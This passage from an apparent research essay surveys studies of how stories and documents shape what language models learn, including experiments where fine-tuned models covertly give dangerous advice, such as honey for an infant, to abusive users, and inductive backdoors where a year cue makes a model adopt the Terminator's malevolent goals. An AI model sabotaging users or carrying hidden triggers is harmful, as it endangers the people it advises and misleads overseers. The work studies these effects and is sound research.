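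It is harder to ensure that the fables teach the intended morals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is already trained as an assistant, and it might soften the thrifty tales by having the ant relent. Nadăș and colleagues used three language models to grade fables on qualities that included moral clarity. The graders' overall rankings of the story-writing models were stable, but their agreement on individual fables was little better than chance. People would therefore need to read a sample from each side and say which moral they drew from it. Otherwise, a mixture meant to be half thrifty might be mostly generous, and a model that had only matched the frequencies in that mixture would appear to prefer generosity.

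## Stories with rival characters: whose traits the assistant adopts

An experiment with opposing fables would show how a small model divides its probability between two morals, but a finished chatbot already has a default persona, the Assistant, which may take more from some characters than from others. *Story Imprinting* tested this in September 2026 by fine-tuning finished models on stories about ordinary people, some of whom react to the same event in different ways, and then checking whose behaviour appeared in conversations with users. It is the closest existing test of what a model does with contradictory lessons from stories, although most of its lessons are deliberately silly.

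### How the researchers made the stories

A language model first wrote a dialogue in which one person asks another for help. It then added narration around the dialogue, so the researchers could change the narration while keeping the dialogue the same. The stories are short and have little plot. In one, Oona asks her colleague Selcuk how long some lemon-tahini bowls will keep in the fridge. She tells him not to use a contaminated dataset, and from then on he slips a fact about crows into nearly every answer.

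In each training example, a user asks for a story and the Assistant replies with the whole text. The request never mentions the behaviour under study. The model therefore only writes about characters who behave oddly towards each other, and doesn't practise behaving that way towards a user.

The researchers tested the models mostly with Bloom, a tool in which another model plays the user for several turns. The conversations cover everyday matters, such as planning a barbecue or feeding a puppy, and don't call for fiction. A judging model grades the transcripts. The main subjects were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, an open model.

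### Sabotage after an insult, and a silent dislike of spreadsheets

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about helpful characters. In 100 of them (1.7%), someone insults the character, who stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly bad advice. In the rest, everyone stays polite and the advice stays good. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became abusive, and in none in which the user remained polite. Without those 100 stories, it gave harmful advice to abusive users in less than 1% of conversations.

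Some of that 16% may have a different cause, since a model that drops its safe advice when a user gets angry may just be giving in. The researchers therefore wrote fixed conversations in which the insult has nothing to do with the advice. In one, the user mentions an eight-month-old son, later insults the Assistant, and then asks whether to mix the boy's oatmeal with banana or with honey, which can give infants botulism.

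GPT-4.1 almost never chose the unsafe option in this test after training on 100 sabotage stories. After 2,000, it did so 8% to 64% of the time, depending on the question. Kimi-K2.6 chose the unsafe option 3% to 22% of the time after only 100 sabotage stories. Stories can clearly teach this behaviour, but the evidence that 100 are enough is weaker than Kimi-K2.6's results suggest, because a version trained on no sabotage stories reached 13% on one question.

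Another experiment conveyed the lesson only through narration. In one set of stories, a character freezes over the keyboard when someone asks about spreadsheets, then gives friendly and correct help. The same set has characters who seem at ease when comforting someone. A second set reverses the body language. The researchers threw out any story in which either of two judging models detected an openly stated preference.

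When asked which of two tasks it would rather do, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time after training on stories whose characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. The figure was 16% after stories whose characters seemed to dislike spreadsheets and 43% after neutral stories. The preference also spread to tasks that were not in the stories. The model trained on characters who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets preferred logic puzzles to finding someone a comforting book or film 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the model trained on characters who seemed to dislike them.

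This matters for fables because narrators often show what they think of an action without stating a moral. An ant might share its grain with a stiff smile and a glance at the shrinking pile. A model trained on this story could learn the reluctance as well as the sharing, so a single story could teach two contradictory lessons.

### Two characters with rival habits

To find out which characters influence the Assistant most, the researchers gave two types of character different habits and trained Kimi-K2.6 on both. In the main pairing, 4,000 stories feature a polite, helpful adviser and another 4,000 feature a dismissive one who wants the conversation to end. The two types never appear in the same story. In half the stories of each type, the person seeking help forbids something, as Oona does. After this trigger, a helpful adviser starts mentioning bees, and a dismissive one starts mentioning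 crows. The other half have no trigger and no animals, so the model can't succeed by mentioning animals every time.

The animals serve as markers of what a model learned from the stories. A chatbot has no ordinary reason to mention bees when a user rules out hot dogs for a barbecue, so if it does, the habit almost certainly came from the stories. Bees might be easier than crows to work into a conversation, so the researchers also trained models with the animals swapped and averaged the results, which cancels out any such advantage. Each comparison uses four models, two for each assignment of animals.

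The Assistant adopted the helpful adviser's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. The helpful adviser also beat four other rivals:

- a sarcastic adviser whose advice is good
- a saboteur who sounds expert but gives dangerous advice
- a peer who works through the problem as an equal
- a person seeking help, who takes up the animal after the adviser forbids something

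The gap was smallest for the person seeking help, at about 30% versus 20%. The researchers call this pattern the affinity effect: the Assistant takes more from characters who resemble it. They found it again in GPT-4.1, at lower rates. They also found it when they changed the trigger and markers so that characters respond to abuse by talking like a pirate or like Shakespeare.

Each habit appeared in the same number of stories, so a model that matched frequencies would have shown both equally often. The mixture formula treats an ordinary conversation as a cue that favours the helpful adviser's stories over the dismissive one's by roughly five to one. Krestnikov's models showed no such preference after training on equal numbers of correct and consistently false solutions, but his test problems, unlike conversations with a chatbot, did not resemble one kind of training text more than the other.

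### Both habits remain in the model

Training taught the models both advisers' habits, and the persona affected which one they showed. The Assistant rarely mentioned the dismissive adviser's animal, which could have meant that the models hadn't learned that habit properly. But when the researchers gave the same trained models a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) telling them to be dismissive, the models mentioned that animal more often than the helpful adviser's.

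A sarcastic prompt had the same effect on models trained with the sarcastic adviser. The prompts for a saboteur and a peer worked less well, mostly suppressing the helpful adviser's habit without bringing out the rival's.

The researchers also changed the persona gradually, using models trained on a rival who gives good advice but is sarcastic, uses numbered lists and ends every reply with a sentence in French. As system prompts added these features one at a time, the Assistant shifted from the ordinary adviser's animal towards the rival's. Two features were enough to make it favour the rival's animal, even when those features were the lists and the French, and the prompt told the model to stay polite. The Assistant can therefore resemble a character in formatting as well as personality.

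This is a context-dependent blend, and a cue as morally irrelevant as a numbered list can help to settle it.

The effect doesn't depend on post-training. The researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories as plain documents. They then used a description and sample dialogues to introduce one of two personas, either a helpful and honest AI assistant or Fred, who would rather watch television than answer questions. The AI assistant took more of its traits from the helpful adviser in all five pairings. Fred took more of his from the dismissive and sarcastic advisers than from the helpful one, but more from the helpful adviser than from the peer or the person seeking help.

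Mixing the stories with text like that in pretraining data made transfer in the base model much weaker. A few thousand fables in a full training corpus might therefore have far less influence than these experiments suggest, although some simpler habits in finished models survived mixing with ordinary chat data.

Given the affinity effect, a chatbot might learn little from the ant who turns the grasshopper away, even in tales that praise the ant, because the ant behaves roughly like the dismissive adviser. The chatbot would probably learn more from an ant that shares.

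This is hard to test because sharing is both the lesson and what makes the ant resemble a helpful assistant, whereas mentioning bees has nothing to do with being helpful. A researcher could separate the lesson from the resemblance by writing about a polite ant who explains why it can't spare any grain and a rude ant who hands over the grain with an insult.

### Future generations or people alive now

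Helpful and dismissive advisers differ in many ways, including the length of their replies. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers varied only the university named on an adviser's mug or sweatshirt, a detail that doesn't affect the plot. They wrote the stories with a placeholder and later filled in a name from either a list of 19 elite universities, such as Yale and Cambridge, or a list of 19 others, such as Wichita State and the University of Northern Iowa.

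The first test again used animals, this time otters and octopuses. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite advisers' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other advisers' in 21.7%. The size of the gap depended on details that shouldn't matter. With dolphins and elephants, it was 25 points when the stories had little narration but only 3 when they had a lot. Kimi-K2.6 showed a gap of 32 points at one learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and 3 points at a higher one. The models adopted the elite advisers' animal more often in every comparison, though sometimes the difference was too small to mean much.

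The researchers then replaced the animals with moral positions. In 6,000 new stories, one character defends a view about whom we should help, while another asks questions and sometimes objects. Half of the defenders argue for longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be among our highest priorities, and the other half argue that people alive now come first.

In one story, Nikhil, who wears an old Yale sweatshirt, says that even a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe for civilisation can matter a great deal. In another, Brandon, who drinks from a Wichita State cup, says that a hungry child is a real harm with clear remedies. The ant in the fable faces a similar choice between giving grain to a hungry neighbour now and keeping it for later, except that the ant is saving for itself.

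These stories contain no trigger, and the speakers never change their minds. The researchers discarded dialogues in which a speaker hedged or conceded. They made three training sets from the same stories, changing only the names of the universities. In the first, speakers from elite universities always defend the future and the others defend the present. The second reverses these positions. The third assigns universities at random, as a baseline. The researchers trained four copies of GPT-4.1 on each set, and later did the same with Kimi-K2.6.

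In one test, the models gave their views on 16 questions, such as whether someone who wants to do good should work on AI safety or on global poverty. A judging model classified the answers as future-focused, present-focused or mixed. In the other test, the models chose which of two invented charities a user should donate to, such as one that watches for new pathogens and one that hands out bednets against malaria. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the future-focused charity, averaged over 24 pairs with the options in both orders. The table shows the percentage of future-focused answers or recommendations.

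| Model and test | Before training | Elite speakers defend the future | Universities at random | Elite speakers defend the present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, own words | 25.2 | 54.8 | 27.5 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1, charities | 16.3 | 71.8 | 69.2 | 44.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6, own words | 23.3 | 84.2 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6, charities | 13.1 | 81.8 | 63.4 | 68.5 |

The models' answers differed clearly depending on which side the elite speakers took. The gap between the two opposite assignments was 34 points for GPT-4.1's answers in its own words and 27 points for its charity recommendations. For Kimi-K2.6, the gaps were 22 and 13 points. The stories were otherwise identical, so only the university names or chance differences between training runs can explain these gaps.

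Training on any version of the stories often changed the answers more than the speakers' universities did. When universities were assigned at random, GPT-4.1's support for the future-focused charities rose from 16.3% to 69.2%. It rose to 44.8% even when speakers from elite universities argued for prioritizing the present. The researchers saw similar shifts after training on neutral stories in other experiments, so fine-tuning itself may be the cause, rather than the arguments. A control set of stories with no moral argument would help settle this.

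GPT-4.1's answers in its own words seem to have barely moved in the baseline, from 25.2% to 27.5%. But the original model often gave mixed answers, while the trained models almost always took a side, so most of the baseline's other answers favoured people alive now. Training on equal numbers of stories on each side had made the model more decisive, perhaps because every speaker in the stories was decisive.

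The same baseline model thus usually defended focusing on the present when asked for its views but recommended the future-focused charity when asked where to donate. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would have concluded that the model consistently favored one side.

The mixture formula can describe the effect of the universities, but not very well. Suppose the model gives a weight w to what elite speakers taught and 1 − w to what the others taught. Let F be the chance of a future-focused answer under the future-focused lesson, and N the chance under the present-focused one. Then

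elite speakers defend the future: wF + (1 − w)N

elite speakers defend the present: (1 − w)F + wN

universities at random: (F + N) / 2

The last line is the average of the other two, so the baseline should fall halfway between them. For GPT-4.1's answers in its own words, the halfway point is 38%, but the baseline was 27.5%. For its charity recommendations, the halfway point is 58%, but the baseline was 69.2%. Both of Kimi's baselines were about 12 points below the halfway point. Chance may explain some of these gaps, since each condition had only four training runs, but assuming a fixed extra weight for elite speakers is probably too simple.

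The free-form questions also covered the same 16 themes as the stories, so the models could have been repeating arguments from training. The charity test is a little less similar to the stories, because its descriptions don't name either position. Neither test shows whether the models would apply the lesson to a question about a neighbour's empty cupboard.

### Surface patterns, prestige or resemblance

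Several results count against the explanation that the model is only copying word patterns, such as writing "crow" after "don't" because the two words often appeared in that order in training. The sabotage took different forms in different situations, and the characters who disliked spreadsheets never said so. The animals also appeared, though less often, when the trigger came in the user's first message, which never happened in the stories.

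Patterns of style are harder to rule out. Helpful advisers give full, friendly answers, as chatbots do, and the experiment with lists and French showed that format can determine which habit appears. The university experiments avoid this problem because their stories differed only in the names.

Another possible explanation for the university results is that models trust prestigious sources. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence against this. Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents that asserted false facts, for instance that cakes should bake at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents to cite well-known experts and institutions, invented ones, or none. The choice of source made no difference to how far the models accepted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests, but it also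 made the documents more generic.

However, all of Slocum and colleagues' documents agreed with one another, so the models never had to choose between sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when texts in a prompt contradict each other, models prefer the sources that seem more credible. That study does not test how models learn from contradictory texts in training.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models can also learn during training which sources to rely on. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements about which famous person a made-up name stood for. One random tag marked the statements that matched the rest of the training data, and another marked those that didn't. When the model later trained on new statements, it learned more from those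 with the tag that had marked matching statements. The effect was small but grew with model size. Pretraining could have taught a larger model to treat Yale as a sign of reliability, so prestige remains a possible explanation of the moral result.

Prestige explains the habit of mentioning otters less naturally. Someone might accept a Yale graduate's view on future generations out of deference, but mentioning otters isn't a claim that anyone could believe. Prestige could explain both results only if it made models imitate people as well as trust them.

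Marks and colleagues lean towards the view that the Assistant adopts the traits of the characters it resembles, and suggest that the model represents it as similar to people from elite universities. They note that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have studied, and cite related work in which the Assistant was close to helpful, professional humans in activation space. The resemblance could be incidental, since both the Assistant and these graduates tend to have technical knowledge, or post-training could have favoured such a persona because it performed better.

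The explanation that the Assistant copies characters because it resembles them is somewhat circular in the case of universities, where the main evidence of resemblance is the copying itself. It makes more sense for helpful characters, because we know independently that the Assistant is helpful.

A system prompt saying that the Assistant studied at Wichita State could help to separate the two explanations. The Assistant's views should then move towards those of the speakers with Wichita State cups if resemblance matters, but continue to match those of the Yale speakers if prestige matters.

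### The challenge to the persona selection model

*Story Imprinting* presents its results as a complication for the persona selection model, according to which each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In these examples, the Assistant only writes stories about other people. A novelist who writes about a poisoner isn't claiming to be one, so the examples should mainly show that the Assistant writes stories when asked. The characters' habits are also arbitrary. Pretraining probably contains no familiar character who is helpful until someone says "don't" and then talks about bees.

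Marks and colleagues point out that praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. They use this analogy to explain why a model trained to write insecure code doesn't become broadly malicious if the user's prompts ask for insecure code. Writing a story on request looks a lot like acting in the school play, yet the sabotage still carried over to the Assistant.

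A defender of the theory could answer that the users asked only for a story, and the Assistant added the sabotage itself by writing a kind adviser who turns on people. An author who keeps doing this unprompted may be revealing something about itself. Researchers could test this answer by having users ask for the sabotage. If the Assistant then stayed safe with abusive users, the defender would have a good case. The answer is weaker for the base model, which learned from plain documents that no Assistant had written.

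A second answer also covers the base model. Marks and colleagues accept that a model can learn about the Assistant from sources other than its own replies, as in the experiment where statements about Pangolin made it answer in German. Stories could likewise teach a model what helpful people do, and the model could apply this to the Assistant because it is helpful too. That would explain the affinity effect and why Fred learned more from the dismissive adviser. The LessWrong commenter's experiment with John and Sam was meant to detect a similar effect, in which sharing one trait with a character leads to sharing others.

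On this account, training changes how a given kind of character behaves, P(answer | prompt, k), more than it changes which character the model selects. This conflicts with the strict version of the theory, which Marks and colleagues already considered too strong, but it fits their own version, in which post-training refines the Assistant as well as selecting it.

They also consider that a model may simulate a whole narrative around the Assistant, including one in which a helpful character becomes corrupted. Stories about advisers who turn on rude people could teach a model how such scenes usually go. This explanation fits the sabotage experiment but not the spreadsheet one, where the preference appeared in a single multiple-choice question.

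These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory more flexible and so harder to refute. *Story Imprinting* proposes an account that doesn't need characters. When the trigger appears in a story, the model is in some internal state, and training links that state to a behaviour. The behaviour reappears whenever a conversation puts the model in a similar enough state.

This account is also flexible, because it doesn't specify which similarities count. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not transfer much more strongly than stories about humans, even though the Assistant is an AI. Being helpful, or wearing a Yale sweatshirt, mattered more, which few people would have predicted.

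Both accounts would be easier to judge if researchers used them to predict, before training, which character's habit the Assistant will adopt. They could base the predictions on how close the model's activations in ordinary conversations are to its activations for each character. The persona selection model would gain support if closeness on traits such as helpfulness predicted the result better than closeness in length, topic and format. Otherwise, there would be less reason to explain the result in terms of personas.

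## Fine-tuning after reading: how documents decide which value is learned

Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot on conversations in which it tells people to mend old coats, cook at home and save a little money. A prudent adviser who wants people to be ready for hard times would give this advice, but so would a mean one who hates to part with anything. Nobody in the conversations asks for material help, so they don't show which adviser the chatbot is learning to imitate. Researchers call such training examples underspecified, because several values would produce the same answers in them and would lead to different answers only in cases the examples leave out.

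L'Estrange saw this problem in the ant when he warned against passing off greed as thrift, and his readers had his commentary to help them tell the two apart. Several recent studies test whether reading can help a language model make this kind of distinction. The documents in most of these studies are meant to affect what the model learns from later examples, whereas the stories in *Story Imprinting* taught a habit directly.

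### Cream cheese, low prices and America

A Model Spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but different explanations for them. In one, the model prefers things that are affordable and easy to get, and in the other it prefers things associated with American culture.

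The researchers midtrained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model, each on synthetic documents discussing a different spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese and tested them on other subjects. The copy trained on documents about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

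Documents that praise low prices could make a model favour cheap furniture even if it never saw the chats about cheese. To test this, Li and colleagues gave some copies the documents and general training as an assistant, but not the cheese chats. In a comparison covering four training runs, these copies expressed the values in new areas less than copies given both the documents and the chats. The researchers also used the method to reduce harmful conduct by AI agents.

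Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether the cheese examples do more for a model that has read the documents than for one that hasn't. If T is how often a model expresses the value, then

extra effect = [T(documents and cheese) − T(documents only)] − [T(cheese only) − T(neither)]

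Suppose a model chooses the affordable item 30% of the time with neither kind of training, 35% after the cheese examples alone and 50% after the documents alone. If it reaches 55% after both, the extra effect is zero, because the cheese examples added five points with or without the documents. If it reaches 70%, the extra effect is 15 points. The table shows the actual results in percentage points.

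| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly positive, Gemma's for pro-American values is marginal, and the other five could be due to chance. Only Granite shows a clear effect for both values. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They found much stronger evidence that the documents shift a model's values on their own.

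A positive extra effect doesn't always mean that the cheese examples strengthened the value. OLMo gave fewer pro-American answers after the documents and the cheese examples than after the documents alone. Its extra effect is positive only because the cheese examples lowered pro-American answers even more, by over nine points, in the version without the documents.

The replication suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the model and the value. It doesn't refute the original result, because it used one training run per condition and the researchers lacked some of the original data and code.

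### A few examples that favour the other motive

Baines and colleagues also built a test in an invented world, where pretraining should have less influence. An AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Under the "Charter", a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, any specialty the run requires and fewer than three runs that week. The run goes to the qualifying crew that has had the least work that year. Under "Coin", the clerk picks the cheapest crew.

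The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow one of these motives. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice. In test cases where the motives conflict, the model trained on documents about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about Coin chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This is better evidence than the cheese experiment that documents can determine which motive a model learns from ambiguous examples.

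The result was easy to undo. When the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the Charter model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

The 164 examples can outweigh so much reading because they are the only ones that distinguish the two motives, and they all favor the same one. A clerk with either motive would have made the other 8,028 assignments, so by Bayes' rule those assignments don't change the weight the documents gave each motive.

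The change did not show in conversation. The Charter model could still explain the Charter and endorsed it about as often as the model trained without the 164 examples, so someone who only asked about its principles would have concluded that it still followed them.

Documents also had less effect when the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated a rule. In another test, the examples covered five of the Charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about them and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 37% and 26%.

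The kind of training also mattered. Reading about the Charter raised a newer Gemma model's Charter-following by 34 points when the researchers fine-tuned it on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for correct ones. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

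### Documents against chat examples in Gemini

In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than Llama 3.1-8B. They used a list of good traits to make two kinds of training data. The first was documents, such as blog posts, emails and Reddit threads, that describe Gemini as having the traits. The second was chats in which the Assistant displays the traits without mentioning the list.

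The tests put the models in situations unlike the training chats. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client has escalating delusions. In another, an auditing model spends five turns trying to make the tested model violate a trait. The chat examples somewhat improved results on all four safety tests. The documents helped on most of them, and often added to the effect of the chats.

The documents were much better at teaching the model to name the traits. When the researchers asked open questions, such as what principles should guide how language models treat people, models trained on the documents gave answers closer to the list than models trained only on chats. But the early versions that could recall the traits didn't reliably show them in conversation. The Charter model had a similar gap between what it endorsed and what it did. A chatbot trained on many fables about generosity may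 therefore be able to state their moral and still advise a user to keep the food rather than share it.

Chat examples have a different weakness. A model can learn too broad a habit from them. The researchers wrote chats in which the Assistant asks for clarification when a request is vague. Each chat was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?" They conclude that if too much of the data has the form "if X then Y", the model learns to always do Y.

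A model can also learn from the wrong part of a story. In many of the early documents, a character criticises Gemini, then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The researchers think this muddled the training signal, and they told the model writing the documents to avoid such plots. A fable in which the grasshopper denounces the ant for a page and then repents in the last line might have the same problem.

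The team describes these results as informal and didn't test most of its advice separately. The list of traits that worked best also explained how to trade one trait off against another and when not to follow a trait. The team suspects that a list without such explanations leads to documents that force a trait into situations where it doesn't belong.

### Favourite teams and political opinions

All these models had read documents that linked the examples to a wider value. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested whether a narrow preference spreads to wider values without such documents. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short exchanges in which the user asks for the Assistant's favourite sports team. The training data for one copy had 98 answers naming teams from coastal states, and the data for the other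 had 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

The test had nine questions, chosen in advance, that asked the models to rate things such as their support for gay marriage or the Republican Party from 0 to 9. The original model put over 95% of the probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, so its answers were nearly fixed.

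Both fine-tuned models moved away from the original in mostly the same way, rather than splitting as predicted, and neither clearly leaned liberal or conservative. They became more supportive of the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. Each also gave some extreme answers, occasionally rating its support for gay marriage at 1, where the original model almost always answered 9.

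Terry then asked the models to explain their unusual ratings. Some explanations supported the rating, but others contradicted it. After rating gay marriage 1, the Southern model sometimes replied that it had meant to answer 9. The coastal model explained one rating with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the training may simply have made the models less coherent or taught them to express opinions, which the original model avoided. Training a third copy on teams from all over the country could have shown how much of the shift was unrelated to region.

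The null result concerns the direction of the change and doesn't show that preferences never spread without explanatory documents. The model trained on archaic bird names began expressing nineteenth-century beliefs without being trained on any new explanation, probably because its pretraining text already linked the names to the period. "Coastal" and "Southern" are vaguer cues, and they overlap because several Southern states have a coast.

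Such effects are generally hard to predict. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for sets of ordinary-looking chat examples that change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. The final collection has 6,575 sets covering eight behaviours. In a test on 64 sets, machine-learning researchers tried to identify a behaviour that the data would cause. They were right 63% of the time and a leading language model was right 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The apparent subject of a set of examples can therefore be a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. Because the search favoured surprising sets, these figures don't show how often ordinary data has side effects.

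### Two traits in one character

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created a link between unrelated traits from scratch. They invented three characters, each with two traits:

- Acaciawl, whose favourite animal is the owl and whose favourite tree is the acacia
- Quanquer, an alien who studies quantum computing in order to conquer humanity
- Ducky, who explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends

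For each character, another model wrote 1,000 documents in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on the mixture. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's traits, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal.

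The untrained trait appeared in none of the models' answers after either the documents or the fine-tuning alone. After both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. A model that had read the documents and was then fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck also began to tell users to let their friendships go.

To test whether any further training would have this effect, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on similar traits that didn't belong to the character. For example, they taught the Acaciawl model to prefer cats or eagles, and the Ducky model to explain science like a schoolteacher or Mickey Mouse. The hidden trait then appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% when they trained on the character's own trait.

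They also tested whether links can form a chain. A second set of 1,000 documents for each character paired the hidden trait with a third one. For Acaciawl, the new documents linked a love of acacias to a love of the city of Gumi, without mentioning owls. Quanquer's third trait was wanting a giant energy-collecting shell built around the star Polaris, and Ducky's was recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. No document described both the trained trait and the third trait. The table shows how often, in percent, a trait that the researchers hadn't trained or asked for appeared in this and other tests.

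| Test after reading the documents | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on similar traits of other characters, look for the hidden trait | 0 and 9 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 4 |
| Ask for the usual trait in the prompt, look for the hidden trait | 56 | 47 | 45 |
| Fine-tune on the hidden trait, look for the usual one | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| Fine-tune on the usual trait, look for the third trait in the chain | 100 | 71 | 64 |

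The mixture formula can explain most of this. Suppose that after the documents, Acaciawl has a weight of one in a thousand when the model answers an ordinary question, too low for anyone to notice its love of acacias, and that Acaciawl is 90 times as likely as the usual Assistant to name the owl as its favourite animal. By Bayes' rule, one such answer in the fine-tuning data raises Acaciawl's weight to about 8%, and two raise it to about 89%. The model then becomes more likely to express a love of acacias too, because that is part of the same character. An answer that names the eagle lowers Acaciawl's weight, so the love of acacias remains unnoticeable. The persona selection model makes the same prediction, and Hahm and colleagues cite it as part of their reason for running the experiment.

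The answers used in training discouraged friendships in an ordinary voice, and the researchers suggest that this may have taught the model not to talk like a duck. That could explain Ducky's zero, which looks like an exception because discouraging friendships should also point to Ducky. In the formula, each of those answers is evidence that the character discourages friendships, but also evidence against it talking like a duck.

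Fables may not work as well as these documents, because the documents often spell out the link between the traits. The instructions for Acaciawl's documents said that a love of owls and acacias is the mark of Acaciawl, and that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. So the documents partly taught the model not to extend the love of acacias to people who like eagles. Storytellers are rarely so explicit. They show one ant that saves food and refuses to share it, and leave the reader to decide whether saving and refusing go together. The study mixed all six styles, so it doesn't show whether the excerpts from novels would have been enough without the encyclopedia entries.

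If fables work this way, a model that had read about ants that are both frugal and mean could show no meanness until someone trained it to be frugal. The chaining test suggests that if other tales described mean characters as suspicious of strangers, training on frugal examples might also make the model suspicious of strangers, even though no tale had connected frugality with suspicion.

### The Terminator in 1984

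In *The Terminator* (1984), a machine travels back from the future to kill Sarah Connor. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a machine of the same type comes to protect her son. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that match those of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it took on the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film.

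The fine-tuning data contained no examples of this switch, so it must have come from what the model already knew. The benevolent goals fit the good Terminator particularly well. Pretraining text about the films describes what Terminators do in each story and links the first film to 1984. Once fine-tuning had made the Terminator a likely character, mentioning that year was enough to bring in the first film's plot.

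The result is easier to explain if the fine-tuning selected a single character, the Terminator, whose goals depend on the year. Good behaviour in other years is then no evidence about 1984, just as the 8,028 ambiguous assignments were no evidence about the clerk's motive. If the good and bad Terminators were separate characters in the mixture formula, each benevolent example would reduce the bad one's weight, and a long run of them should leave it with almost none, which would make the result surprising. The single-character explanation is only an interpretation, because the experiment measured the model's behaviour and not how it represented the character.

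The model therefore ended up with a context-dependent blend, which a test that never mentioned 1984 would have missed.

The same paper reports a second experiment that may help explain Terry's null result. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which identifies him on its own. The model adopted a Hitler persona. Terry used about as many examples, but they listed 98 favourite teams, which doesn't fit any real fan. Fine-tuning may generalise furthest when the examples all fit one well-known character.

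The ant is such a character, and it also has two stories. It is a careful saver in the familiar fable and a thief in "Zeus and the Ant". A model fine-tuned to give advice in the voice of the sensible ant might become less honest if the prompt mentioned Zeus or a neighbour's crops. The effect would probably be weaker than with the Terminator, because "Zeus and the Ant" is much less famous than either film and no single date identifies it.

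How developers teach a lesson can also make it depend on context. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, each under a fixed system prompt. They measured how much the habit weakened under other prompts. Habits carried over widely when the training prompt was something like "You are a helpful assistant", and less when the training prompt had moved the model's activations far from their default state. The correlation between this distance and how much the habit weakened was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

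To test whether the distance was the cause, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt, then taught it habits under that prompt. For flattery, the gap between the playful prompt and the others shrank from 26 points to 6. For goblins, it shrank only from 62 to 51. A model that learns thrift while playing an ant in a fable might therefore apply the lesson mostly in fables, while one that learns it as an ordinary assistant might apply it everywhere.

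### Prudence or meanness

These methods could show whether stories decide what a model learns from examples of frugality. A researcher would first train one copy of a model on fables in which an ant saves so that nobody goes hungry in winter and gives grain to neighbours who run out. The researcher would train a second copy on fables in which the ant saves in the same ways but can't bear to part with a grain, even when its store is overflowing. Both copies would then be fine-tuned on the same advice about mending, cooking and saving, none of which involves another person. Finally, the researcher would ask both copies about a hungry neighbour, and about matters that appear in neither the fables nor the advice, such as tipping a waiter or lending a ladder.

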